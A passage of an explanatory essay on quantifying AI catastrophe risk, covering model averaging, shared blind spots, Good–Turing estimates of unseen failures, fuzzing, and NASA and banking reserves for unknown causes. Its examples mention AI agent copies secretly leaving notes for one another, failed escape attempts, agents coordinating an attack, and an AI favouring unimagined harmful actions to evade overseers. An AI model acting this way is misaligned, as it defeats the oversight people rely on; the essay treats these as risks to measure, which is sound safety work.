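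The developer could instead score the models on frequent events, such as alarms or failed escape attempts. This would be worth doing because it might expose a bad model, as the O-ring data did. But it could not show which of the remaining models to trust about a catastrophe, just as the warm-weather flights could not show what would happen at 31°F.

No choice of weights can add a new mechanism to the average, either. In *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, Yoo (2018) notes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, that a weighted mix of models cannot reproduce a true process that works in some other way, such as by adding the models' effects together. In the invented example, the average must lie between 4 and 30 in 10,000. If each model covered different pathways, the developer should instead add the three figures, giving 44 in 10,000.

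Many AI risk estimates may be lower bounds. If the developer's, evaluator's and insurer's figures are all true lower bounds on the same total risk, that risk is at least 30 in 10,000, the highest of the three. Averaging them to 7.8 in 10,000 discards the most informative figure. Averaging makes sense only if each figure estimates the total risk and could be too high or too low.

### The case for several AI risk models

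The specialists Jackson and colleagues convened were moving toward agreement that the field needs several risk models. One reason is that different decisions call for different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is precise near that threshold, while a developer choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately describes how each safeguard works.

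The other reason is uncertainty about structure. Jackson and colleagues argue that if models built on different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in those answers should rise. If the answers differ, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Models might also rank two safeguards in the same order while giving very different figures for total damage, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that consistent rankings may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. They cite Bayesian model averaging in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting as a precedent.

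Weather forecasting is the weakest of these precedents for AI, since forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Disagreement between AI risk models would still be useful without such feedback. If the insurer estimates a much higher risk than the developer because the insurer assumes that agents learn from failed attempts, the developer knows to test that assumption.

Jackson and colleagues say that methods for combining the outputs of several models still need research. They also describe a published suite of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, built with the method of Murray and colleagues. The models in this suite cover different kinds of attack and share one procedure, so they are not rivals. A better test would have separate teams model the same catastrophe with different methods, without seeing each other's lists of pathways.

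### Shared omissions

Agreement between models is reassuring only if their builders would have made different mistakes. Climate science is a good place to check this because researchers can compare many models with observations. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) note in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that research groups share literature, ideas, evaluation data and even code, so models with different names may have similar biases.

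Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, measured the overlap. They compared 24 climate models with observations from 1979 to 1999 on 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and mapped where each model was wrong. They then calculated how many fully independent models would carry the same amount of information. One of their methods uses the correlations between the models' error maps:

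M_eff = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. If the errors are unrelated, M_eff equals the number of models, and if they are identical, it equals one.

By this method, the 24 models counted as only three or four independent ones. Even after Pennell and Reichler removed the error pattern the models shared, the count was only about 7.5, or about 9 by another method. One more model would have added only 1 to 1.5 percent more information, compared with about 4 percent if the models had been independent. Models from the same research center were especially alike, but the overlap extended across all the centers.

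If every pair of M models has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to M / [1 + (M − 1)r²]. With a correlation of 0.5, 24 models count as about 3.6 uncorrelated models, and adding more models with that correlation never raises the count above four. A large ensemble from one research community can therefore count for little more than a small one.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI climate models, all trained to reproduce the same reconstruction of past weather, with five traditional models based on physical equations. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between the AI models was only about a third of the variance between the traditional ones. The researchers suggest this is because the AI models all learned the same seasonal cycle. When they raised sea surface temperatures by 2°C,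 beyond anything in the training data, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled, though the new figure is imprecise. One AI model simulated cooling over much of the world's land.

Models can disagree too much. Landsberg and colleagues found that the traditional models had larger biases than the AI models and that their combined range was too wide. But the AI models' close agreement under familiar conditions did not reliably predict how they would behave under new ones.

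AI risk models could share mistakes for several reasons. The two leading methods that Jackson and colleagues compare come from teams whose members wrote the workshop paper together. The paper suggests that groups could reuse standard components, such as lists of an attacker's steps. This would make models easier to compare, but it would also copy any omission in those lists into every model that used them. Jackson and colleagues also warn that when language models stand in for experts, their estimates depend heavily on training data. Nobody can yet calculate M_eff for AI risk models, because that requires comparing them with observed outcomes. Comparing the models only with one another would not reveal an error they all share.

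Omissions shared by several risk models can distort their rankings of safeguards as well as their estimates of total risk. If the developer, the evaluator and the insurer have all overlooked the possibility that copies of an AI leave notes for one another, all three of their models will undervalue sealing off the shared file store. All three could then wrongly agree that this safeguard is a low priority.

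An ensemble is more useful for finding pathways that only some of its models omit, provided the developer compares the models' lists of pathways before averaging their probabilities. Suppose that only the insurer's model includes a certain pathway, with a probability of 20 in 10,000. If that model has a weight of 0.1, the pathway adds only 2 in 10,000 to the average, because the calculation treats its absence from the other models as an estimate of zero. That is reasonable if the other teams considered the pathway and rejected it, which their records of exclusions should show. If they never thought of it, they should estimate its probability and add it to their models before the developer averages the probabilities.

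## Estimating unseen mechanisms from the record of surprises

Comparing risk models cannot reveal a mechanism that all of them omit. Past incidents provide separate evidence, because analysts can count how often an incident revealed a new mechanism. A developer that keeps running into new mechanisms probably has more to find.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the standard method for this at Bletchley Park, where they were breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Suppose a developer has recorded n incidents, and f₁ is the number of mechanisms that appear exactly once in the record. The Good–Turing estimate is

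P(next incident shows an unseen mechanism) ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose the next incident has already happened, so the record holds n + 1 incidents, and that they were equally likely to happen in any order. Each incident is then equally likely to be the latest. The latest incident shows a new mechanism only if no other incident in the record shares its mechanism, so the probability of a new mechanism is the expected number of one-off mechanisms among n + 1 incidents, divided by n + 1. The developer has only n incidents to count, but one more would hardly change the proportion.

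Suppose the invented developer has recorded 40 near-misses. Five familiar mechanisms account for 34 of them, and each of the other six had its own mechanism. The chance that the next near-miss will show an unseen mechanism is then about 6 in 40, or 15 percent.

A mechanism is "unseen" here if it is absent from the incident record, even if the risk model includes it. For example, theft of the AI system is one of the three pathways in the developer's model, so a first attempted theft would involve an unseen mechanism that is already modeled. If the developer adds every mechanism it sees to the model, the 15 percent is therefore an upper estimate of the chance that the next near-miss will involve an unmodeled mechanism.

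With only 40 incidents, the estimate is also very imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. If the incidents are independent, then with confidence of at least 1 − γ the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the true probability. For 40 incidents and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.83, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Getting the margin down to 5 percentage points would take more than 10,000 incidents. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is smaller. Even so, ordinary chance variation of two or three in the number of one-off mechanisms would move the estimate between about 9 and 21 percent.

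### Deciding when to stop looking for bugs

Software testers have far more data. Many of them use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to another program to try to crash it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) models fuzzing as an ecological survey of a rainforest, where each input is an animal and each distinct path through the program's code is a species. The main hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the available information about those not yet found.

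Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. AFL's own display was much less helpful because it showed the time since the last new path, which fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, as though the search were becoming more productive. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes.

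Böhme put the total number of paths at 5,408, using a related formula that estimates how many species remain instead of how likely the next one is. If f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice, the number still unseen is about

[(n − 1) / n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies such methods to machine learning, describes this type of estimate as a lower bound. If two of the hypothetical developer's mechanisms had each appeared twice, about nine more would remain to be found. Those nine would share a 15 percent chance, an average of less than 2 percent each.

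In fuzzing, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new vulnerability, because most new paths are harmless. But it applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

Later work found that the estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that it can be too high when one run reveals many new things. In their example, after 99 runs of a program, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one run. The hundredth run enters an unexplored region and raises that number to 1,021, so the estimated "probability" jumps from 0.04 to more than 10. They instead count the runs that reached at least one such piece of code, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, this cut the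 median error to a fifth.

The same correction is useful for incidents because a single incident can reveal more than one unfamiliar mechanism, as the July attack on Hugging Face did. If three of the hypothetical developer's six one-off mechanisms had come from a single near-miss, only four near-misses would have revealed a one-off mechanism, and the estimate would be 10 percent.

The estimate can be too low when the search adapts. Many fuzzers build on inputs that have already reached new code, which makes a given error easier to find as the search continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such searches. An engineer might have to run a search orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety the estimate suggested. Böhme had been more optimistic in an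 earlier study about AFL, which also adapts. AI agents adapt too, as the agents in July did when they built on one another's discoveries.

### The same method applied to AI agents

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used 5,001 real sessions in which AI agents helped people write software. A language model described what went wrong in the failed sessions, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. They then drew sessions at random to simulate a developer testing an agent. Because they had the whole collection, they could calculate the true chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure. That chance started at around 15 percent and slowly fell below 10 percent.

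If a developer checks an estimate repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, they will stop too early more often than the stated confidence level implies. Li and colleagues derived an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a new failure was below 10 percent. When an unreliable automated judge labeled most of the sessions, they needed only about 900 fully reliable labels, but almost 9,000 sessions.

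These numbers are discouraging for anyone hoping to certify much smaller risks this way. They also come from ordinary coding failures, which are far more common than near-misses.

The method treats sessions as independent. Li and colleagues leave "swarms of interacting agents" to future work, so their guarantee would not have covered the July attack. A developer could have tested thousands of agents one at a time, found hardly any new failures toward the end, and still had no evidence of how the agents would behave once they could exchange messages.

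### Fewer surprises to come, or more

Under the assumptions of Li and colleagues, the chance of a new failure can never rise as testing continues, because each discovery leaves fewer failures unseen. An early version of this idea is the Jelinski–Moranda model of software reliability, from 1972. A program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ, and programmers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After k repairs, the failure rate is

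φ × (N − k)

If a program has ten faults and each causes 0.2 failures a year, it averages two failures a year at first and 1.8 after the first repair. A surprise therefore leads to a lower failure rate, provided that someone repairs the fault it revealed.

Alternatively, surprises might arrive at a steady rate that nobody knows. A discovery then uses nothing up, and its main importance is as evidence about the rate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate, λ, with a gamma distribution. This has two settings, a and b, and a mean of a/b, roughly as if the analyst had already seen a surprises in b years. Before any new data, the probability density of λ is proportional to

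λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

The probability of k surprises in t years follows the Poisson distribution and is proportional to λ^k e^(−λt). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, giving

λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with a mean of

(a + k) / (b + t)

Each surprise adds one to the top of this fraction, and each year adds one to the bottom. A single surprise leaves the estimate higher than it was at the start if (a + 1)/(b + t) is greater than a/b. Multiplying out and canceling gives b > at, which is the same as

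(a/b) × t < 1

The left side is the number of surprises the analyst had expected to see by time t. So one surprise raises the estimated rate if and only if that number is less than one.

Suppose the hypothetical developer starts with a = 1 and b = 5, so it expects one unmodeled near-miss every five years, or 0.2 a year.

| When the first surprise comes | Number expected by then | Yearly rate estimated just before | Yearly rate estimated just after |
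|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| After 5 years | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After 10 years | 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The surprise doubles the estimate in every row, compared with the day before. After ten quiet years, though, the estimate has fallen so far that doubling it still leaves it below the original 0.2. The size of the jump depends on how sure the developer was at the start. Settings of a = 10 and b = 50 also give an initial estimate of 0.2 a year, but a surprise after one year would raise it only to about 0.22.

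The two models are more similar than they look, because developers rarely know how many faults they started with. Finding a fault removes it, but is also evidence that there were many. If the developer's uncertainty about N follows a Poisson distribution, these effects cancel exactly, and the expected number of remaining faults doesn't depend on how many have been found. If the developer is less certain than that, and considers both five faults and fifty plausible, a discovery can raise the expected number remaining. A discovery is therefore reassuring only to someone who already had a good idea of the total, and nobody has one for advanced AI.

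### Unimagined, imagined and observed catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to pair scenario writers with insurance underwriters includes a formal model of unseen catastrophes. The model divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not observed, and those that have happened. Catastrophes can move only forward through these categories, as people think of them or live through them.

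Each type of catastrophe k happens at random at a steady yearly rate λ_k and causes an average loss of ξ_k, so its expected yearly loss is λ_k × ξ_k. The total risk is the sum over all three categories. Carpenter and colleagues estimate only the part that their process can reach:

Estimated yearly loss = Σ_observed λ̂_k ξ̂_k + Σ_imagined λ̂_k ξ̂_k

where the hats mark estimates. For observed catastrophes, the estimated rate is the number of events divided by the number of years, and the estimated loss is the average of past losses. For imagined ones, the underwriters supply both figures.

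The inspiration is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. This detail gives underwriters a specific event to price, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that it can also reveal points where someone could have intervened.

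To measure what the writing adds, they compare their estimate with that of an analyst who writes no scenarios but happens to take account of a fraction π_k of each imagined risk. The analyst's estimate is lower by

Σ_imagined (1 − π_k) λ̂_k ξ̂_k

For example, suppose underwriters give an imagined catastrophe a yearly rate of 2 in 1,000 and a loss of $50 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.3 counts only $30 million of this.

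Carpenter and colleagues prove that this analyst also understates how much losses could vary. If such analysts gradually improve without writing scenarios, the advantage of writing them is greatest in the early rounds. The paper also proves that there is a best time to stop writing scenarios, which may be never. In practice, the rule is to write another scenario as long as the expected benefits exceed the cost.

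These results are weaker than they may sound, because they measure the analyst's shortfall against the estimate itself, not the true risk. Adding positive terms to a sum always makes it larger, but makes it more accurate only if the underwriters' figures are reasonable. The main version of the model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues do consider underwriters who panic at a lurid scenario and greatly overestimate its risk, but argue that keeping the writers and underwriters separate allows the underwriters to be skeptical. The model also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario and that catastrophes arrive independently, although Carpenter and colleagues concede that one real attack may make others more likely.

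No AI catastrophes have occurred so far, so the observed part of the formula gives an estimated rate of zero. The paper's formula for the variance of that rate, λ̂/T for T years of observation, also gives zero. Taken literally, this means no risk and no uncertainty. A gamma distribution would avoid the problem, since its parameters a and b keep the estimate above zero even without any events. As it stands, the whole estimate for AI depends on imagined catastrophes, and nobody can yet check the figures for these against experience.

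In this scheme, an unmodeled near-miss can serve the same purpose as a scenario. When the invented developer's engineer found the notes, a catastrophe caused by cooperating copies moved from the unimagined category to the imagined one, where underwriters could price it. But Carpenter and colleagues take the remaining unimagined risk as given and have no rule for revising it. Each new scenario removes one item from that category, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model, although they accept that AI and human creativity may add others. They also warn that scenario writers may become overconfident about what is left. An AI system trying to evade its overseers might favor harmful actions that nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

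### Why counts of AI surprises can mislead

All of these calculations need a representative record of incidents, and public records of AI incidents aren't representative. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, for example, depends largely on what companies notice and publish. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which examines 36 public AI incidents along with some invented ones, rates 83 percent of its cases as critical or high in severity. It attributes this partly to minor incidents being less likely to appear in court documents or regulatory filings.

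Selective reporting can bias the Good–Turing estimate in either direction. If a company publishes the first example of each mechanism and leaves out repeats, almost every mechanism will appear once and the estimate will approach 100 percent. If it withholds its strangest incidents, the estimate will be too low. Bug archives have a similar weakness. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that bug reports show that someone filed a defect, but not how many users encountered it. A developer should therefore count every occurrence, including repeats, from its internal logs.

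The number of surprises also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic, for example, found its first three break-ins only when it searched old test runs. An analyst who dated those incidents by their discovery would see a sudden burst of surprises caused by the search. It would be better to date incidents by when they happened and to measure the rate per run instead of per year. Using a per-run rate would also keep a developer from mistaking growth in the number of its agents for a growing tendency to fail.

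A bigger difficulty is that each new AI model changes the pool of possible failures. If the messaging in July spread from training that taught agents to cooperate, as OpenAI believes, a complete list of earlier models' failures might not have included it. The developer can count each model's incidents separately, which leaves very few to work with, or combine the counts and accept that some of the evidence is out of date. The fixed-pool model is reasonable for one AI system that does the same kind of work in the same environment while its developer repairs each fault. For a company that releases several models a year, it is safer to assume an unknown but steady rate, although the rate may well be rising as agents become more capable.

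Counts also depend on how finely analysts group mechanisms. Suppose three of the invented developer's six one-off mechanisms each involved copies communicating through a different shared service. If analysts count these as one mechanism seen three times, three one-off mechanisms remain and the estimate falls from 15 to 7.5 percent. If they treat every near-miss as a separate mechanism, the estimate rises to 100 percent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in text, where grouping items by wording leaves paraphrases separate and inflates the number of one-off items.

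One sensible option, from Li and colleagues, is to count a failure as new if existing fixes for earlier failures would not have addressed it. This is close to grouping incidents by the safeguards that would stop them. The developer should write down whichever rule it chooses before counting, since a small change in the grouping can halve the result.

Even a perfect count would measure only frequency. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does, and that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage. Suppose one unseen mechanism has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any given near-miss. It has a 99.6 percent chance of not appearing in 40 near-misses, and it adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next near-miss will reveal a new mechanism. Yet it could be the mechanism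 most likely to end in catastrophe. Other mechanisms might produce no near-misses, because nothing would stop them the first time they occurred.

The invented developer therefore can't add its 15 percent to a modeled risk of 4 in 10,000, because the 15 percent is the chance that a near-miss will involve a new mechanism. To turn it into a reserve for unknown causes, the developer would also need to know how often near-misses happen and how likely a new mechanism is to cause a catastrophe. It can count the near-misses, but a record of only events that ended harmlessly is poor evidence of how often such events would end in disaster.

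## Setting aside a reserve for unknown causes

The hypothetical developer could instead start from its total risk, since it could not determine from a count of past surprises how much probability to set aside for undiscovered mechanisms. If it had a rough estimate of the total, perhaps from the record of similar systems, it could subtract the modeled risk and hold the remainder as a reserve for unknown causes. Engineers working for NASA developed this method for spacecraft after two fatal accidents showed how much calculations could underestimate risk.

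### Working backward from the total

In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) start with an ordinary fault tree and add an input labeled "unknown causes" to the OR gate below the top event. This input has no branches of its own, because nobody knows what they would be. An OR gate is appropriate because an unknown cause could make the system fail even if none of the listed causes occurred. The new input serves the same purpose as the leak term that Murray and colleagues set to zero.

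Next, the analysts estimate the probability of failure from any cause, using the record of similar systems. For example, the failure rates of launch vehicles have leveled off at about 1 in 200 launches. An engineer could therefore doubt that a new rocket would fail less than once in 500 launches, whatever its fault tree implied.

The analysts then solve for the missing branch. If known and unknown causes are independent,

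total = known + unknown − known × unknown

and rearranging gives

unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the fault tree gives a failure probability of 0.10 and the analysts believe the total is 0.30. The unknown branch then has a probability of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli actually use a range of values for each input, and their simulation gives the unknown branch an average of 0.23. Either way, unknown causes are more than twice as likely as known ones to make the system fail.

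The subtraction sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the analysts had believed the total was 0.05, the unknown branch would have come out negative. The fault tree and the historical record would then conflict, and the analysts would have to find out which one is wrong.

### What the independence assumption does

The product in the first formula is the chance that a known cause and an unknown cause both occur, assuming the two are independent. Everett and Dezfuli defend this assumption by arguing that engineers have studied the known causes closely, so any cause they missed is probably unrelated to the known ones.

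The independence assumption affects the size of the unknown branch, but not how much the branch adds to the total. In the example, the unknown branch would be 0.20 if known and unknown causes could never occur together, and 0.30 if every known failure came with an unknown one. In both cases it raises the total from 0.10 to 0.30. When the probabilities are as small as the hypothetical developer's, independence makes the product of the two probabilities negligible, so the developer can add its reserve to its modeled risk.

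Assuming independence is a more serious problem if an unknown cause makes a known one more likely. For example, notes passed between copies of an agent might help it escape. The modeled figure would then be wrong too, and a reserve calculated by subtracting it would be the wrong size.

Everett and Dezfuli also assume that the uncertainties in the two figures are correlated. Poor safety management, for instance, could make both known and unknown failures more likely, so an analyst who has underestimated one has probably underestimated the other. Their example uses the extreme case, pairing the lowest plausible value of the known risk with the lowest plausible value of the total, and so on up to the highest, which makes the calculation easy. They acknowledge that the opposite assumption is also defensible, since unknown causes might have nothing in common with known ones.

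### The completeness factor

The analysts formed their belief about the total before they saw the fault tree's result, and the result should change it. Everett and Dezfuli connect the two with a completeness factor:

completeness = known / total

Everett and Dezfuli treat this factor as uncertain, with an average of 0.3. In the slides for their paper, they describe that value as roughly consistent with NASA's guidance for new systems developed under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle.

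If the fault tree gives 0.10 and captures about 30 percent of the risk, the total should be about 0.33, compared with the analysts' earlier estimate of 0.30. Combining the two estimates with Bayes' theorem gives an average of 0.32 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.08. In the slides, a manager who looked only at the fault tree would accept the risk with great confidence, while one who looked at the updated total would probably reject it.

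The updated total looks more certain than it should. The calculation treats the result of one fault tree analysis as 100 independent samples, which shrinks the uncertainty from that source to about a tenth. The analysts may also have counted the Shuttle's record twice, because it could have informed both the belief about the total and the completeness factor.

The method has practical advantages over a single lump sum. Analysts can put an unknown branch under any event in the tree, so the invented developer could have one for the barrier and another for the monitor, and give the larger figure to whichever it has tested less. Successful operation also counts as evidence. A rocket with a 22 percent chance of failing from unknown causes on each flight would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing 20 flights without such a failure, so after 20 good flights the analysts would have to lower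 that figure, while an ordinary fault tree would hardly change.

Everett and Dezfuli point out that leaving the unknown branch out of a fault tree also means assuming a level of completeness, 100 percent.

### What the Shuttle's risk models missed

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses the Shuttle program's latest risk model, which incorporated 30 years of flights, to calculate retrospectively the risk at earlier stages of the program. It estimates that the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, was about 1 in 12.

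Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, then estimated what a thorough analysis would have found without the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They lowered the probabilities of the two kinds of failure responsible, solid rocket motor failures and debris strikes, and got a risk of 1 in 42. On these figures, a thorough analysis in 1981 would have captured only about 29 percent of the risk. Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk was about five times the known risk.

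Estimates made at the time varied far more. In 1982 a consulting firm relied on engineering judgment and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another firm made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. An unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The 1 in 35 estimate was much closer to this than the one based on engineering judgment, which gives some support to starting from the historical record.

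The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight may be somewhat high. Hamlin found that the risk did not fall much over the first 25 flights. If it had stayed at 1 in 12, NASA would have had only about a 12 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely, as it did.

The two Shuttle accidents are also weaker evidence about missing mechanisms than they first appear. Benjamin and colleagues classify both as underappreciated risks, because engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but put the probabilities too low. A reserve modeled on the Shuttle therefore has to cover underestimated probabilities as well as missing mechanisms.

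Nuclear power offers clearer examples of missing mechanisms but fewer accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000, whereas the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted 1 in 20,000. At Three Mile Island, in 1979, operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, a factor the study had left out. At Chernobyl, in 1986, operators made errors of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. The actual rate was four times the prediction, but with only three accidents, a 95 percent range for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12.

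Rockets have failed often enough to give better statistics. About 28 percent of the first five launches of new rockets failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches. The difference is again a factor of four, although some of the improvement came from better technology rather than from discovering hidden faults.

### NASA's margins

NASA (2014) based guidance on this history in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. The handbook compares the reserve to the spare weight that spacecraft designers allow for parts that turn out heavier than planned. Engineers divide the highest total risk they will accept on the first flight by a "safety performance factor", the ratio of total risk to known risk. If the limit on total risk is 0.01 and the factor is 5, known causes may contribute no more than 0.002.

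The factor depends on how an organization works as well as on what it builds.

| Conditions | Factor | Implied completeness | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 1 | 100 percent | Several mature rockets |
| Little time pressure, safety comes first, familiar technology | 2 | 50 percent | Delta rocket |
| Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety | 3 | 33 percent | Atlas rocket |
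| Significant time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 5 | 20 percent | Space Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure and technology well beyond past experience, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | 10 | 10 percent | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

The hypothetical developer has a modeled risk of 4 in 10,000 and a ceiling of 10 in 10,000, so it passes only if its total risk is at most 2.5 times its modeled risk. To justify a factor that low, it would have to show that it works with familiar technology and without much time pressure. An AI company racing its competitors to build something new looks more like the Shuttle or Soyuz programs, so its total risk would be 20 or 40 in 10,000.

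Even these factors could be too low for AI. NASA says they apply only if the known risk comes from a full-scope analysis and is consistent with experience of similar systems. They do not apply if analysts have knowingly left out important sources of risk, as AI risk modelers do when they cut hundreds of scenarios to a handful.

NASA expects the reserve to shrink as engineers find and fix hidden problems. In its handbook, total risk falls roughly exponentially and levels off after about 125 flights. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk instead fell in steps, mostly after accidents had shown engineers what to fix. When NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a directive to stop using Freon, more debris hit the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. A developer should therefore reduce its reserve when it has found and fixed a problem, not merely because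 time has passed. A new AI model may also be more like a new rocket than another flight of an old one.

NASA had trouble getting its programs to use margins. Benjamin and colleagues report that safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons encouraged numerical risk models but did not require any margin for what the models missed. In its annual report for 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel called for "a healthy margin" between calculated risk and the acceptable limit for the agency's new rocket and crew capsule. NASA still teaches the idea in its training material *Understanding Risk* (2024), which states that unknown and underappreciated risks may contribute to a mission's overall risk.

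### Extra capital for what a bank's model misses

Bank supervisors go further and require the reserve. Some large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to cover trading losses. A common measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on 1 day in 100. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in the UK, requires any bank that uses such a model to identify the risks the model does not capture adequately and hold additional capital against them. It calls this the "risks not in VaR" framework.

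The Prudential Regulation Authority's framework covers risks such as basis risk (the danger that two prices that usually move together will separate) and unusual events that could hurt the business. It will be renamed "risks not in models" in January 2028, when the version in the Authority's *Market risk* (2026) takes effect.

The bank has to name and measure each omission, so the extra capital is closer to the NRC's treatment of missing scope than to Everett and Dezfuli's unknown branch, which covers causes that nobody can name. An AI developer could do the same by listing its known gaps, such as cooperation between its agents and another company's, and giving each a rough figure. It would still need a separate reserve for gaps it doesn't know about.

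A bank can also use its capital to pay for a loss. The invented developer's reserve is a probability, 4 in 10,000, so its only effect is to reduce the modeled risk that the developer may take on while staying under its ceiling.

Under the banking rules, every omission a bank finds in its risk model may require it to hold more capital, so the bank has a reason not to look. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects banks to search systematically for poorly captured risks and to keep the analysis up to date. A regulator that required reserves from AI developers would need a similar rule.

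Murray and colleagues' method uses a leak term of zero, but this doesn't show whether any AI developer or regulator holds a reserve, since a company could keep one without publishing it. A reserve can affect a decision only where someone has also set a numerical risk ceiling.

### Three ways to adjust the reserve after a near-miss

Suppose the invented developer had set aside 4 in 10,000 for unknown causes before its engineer found the notes. Its modeled risk was also 4 in 10,000, so its total was 8 in 10,000 and its list of causes was 50 percent complete. Adding the pathway for cooperation between copies, at 3 in 10,000, raises the modeled risk to 7 in 10,000, and the developer has to decide what to do with the reserve.

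| Rule | Modeled risk | Reserve | Total risk | Against a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the reserve down | 7 | 1 | 8 | Under |
| Refill the reserve | 7 | 4 | 11 | Over |
| Keep completeness at one half | 7 | 7 | 14 | Over |

Drawing the reserve down makes sense if the developer trusts its original estimate of the total risk. The notes then identify part of the unknown risk but leave the total unchanged. Everett and Dezfuli's formula gives this answer if the total stays fixed, and it is the same step as moving probability from a catch-all hypothesis to a new explanation. But the developer can't do it indefinitely. If it found another mechanism with a probability of 3 in 10,000, the modeled risk would reach 10 in 10,000, so the original estimate of 8 must have been too low.

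A developer should refill the reserve if it believes that finding one mechanism leaves the expected risk from the undiscovered ones unchanged. This holds in the fixed-pool model when uncertainty about the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution. With other starting beliefs, a surprise can raise or lower the expected number of faults still undiscovered.

Keeping completeness at one half makes sense if the developer had no independent estimate of the total and assumed that its list covered half of it. If the listed half turns out to be bigger, the unlisted half must be bigger too. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that known and unknown risks might stay in proportion because a repair often protects against more than the failure that prompted it. After the Columbia accident, NASA began scanning the Shuttle's surface in orbit for damage from foam, and the same scans could reveal damage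 from tiny meteoroids. But this argument is about repairs, and it doesn't show that adding a pathway to a list should increase the estimated risk from everything still missing. Holding completeness constant permanently would also mean that no amount of searching could make the list more complete.

Everett and Dezfuli's full method, which updates the total, gives a result between these extremes. The old estimate of the total was 8, while dividing a modeled risk of 7 by a completeness of one half gives 14. If the developer is equally unsure of both totals, and measures its uncertainty in ratios, its best estimate is √(8 × 14), or about 10.6. The result moves closer to 8 the more the developer trusts the old total, and closer to 14 the more it trusts its estimate of completeness.

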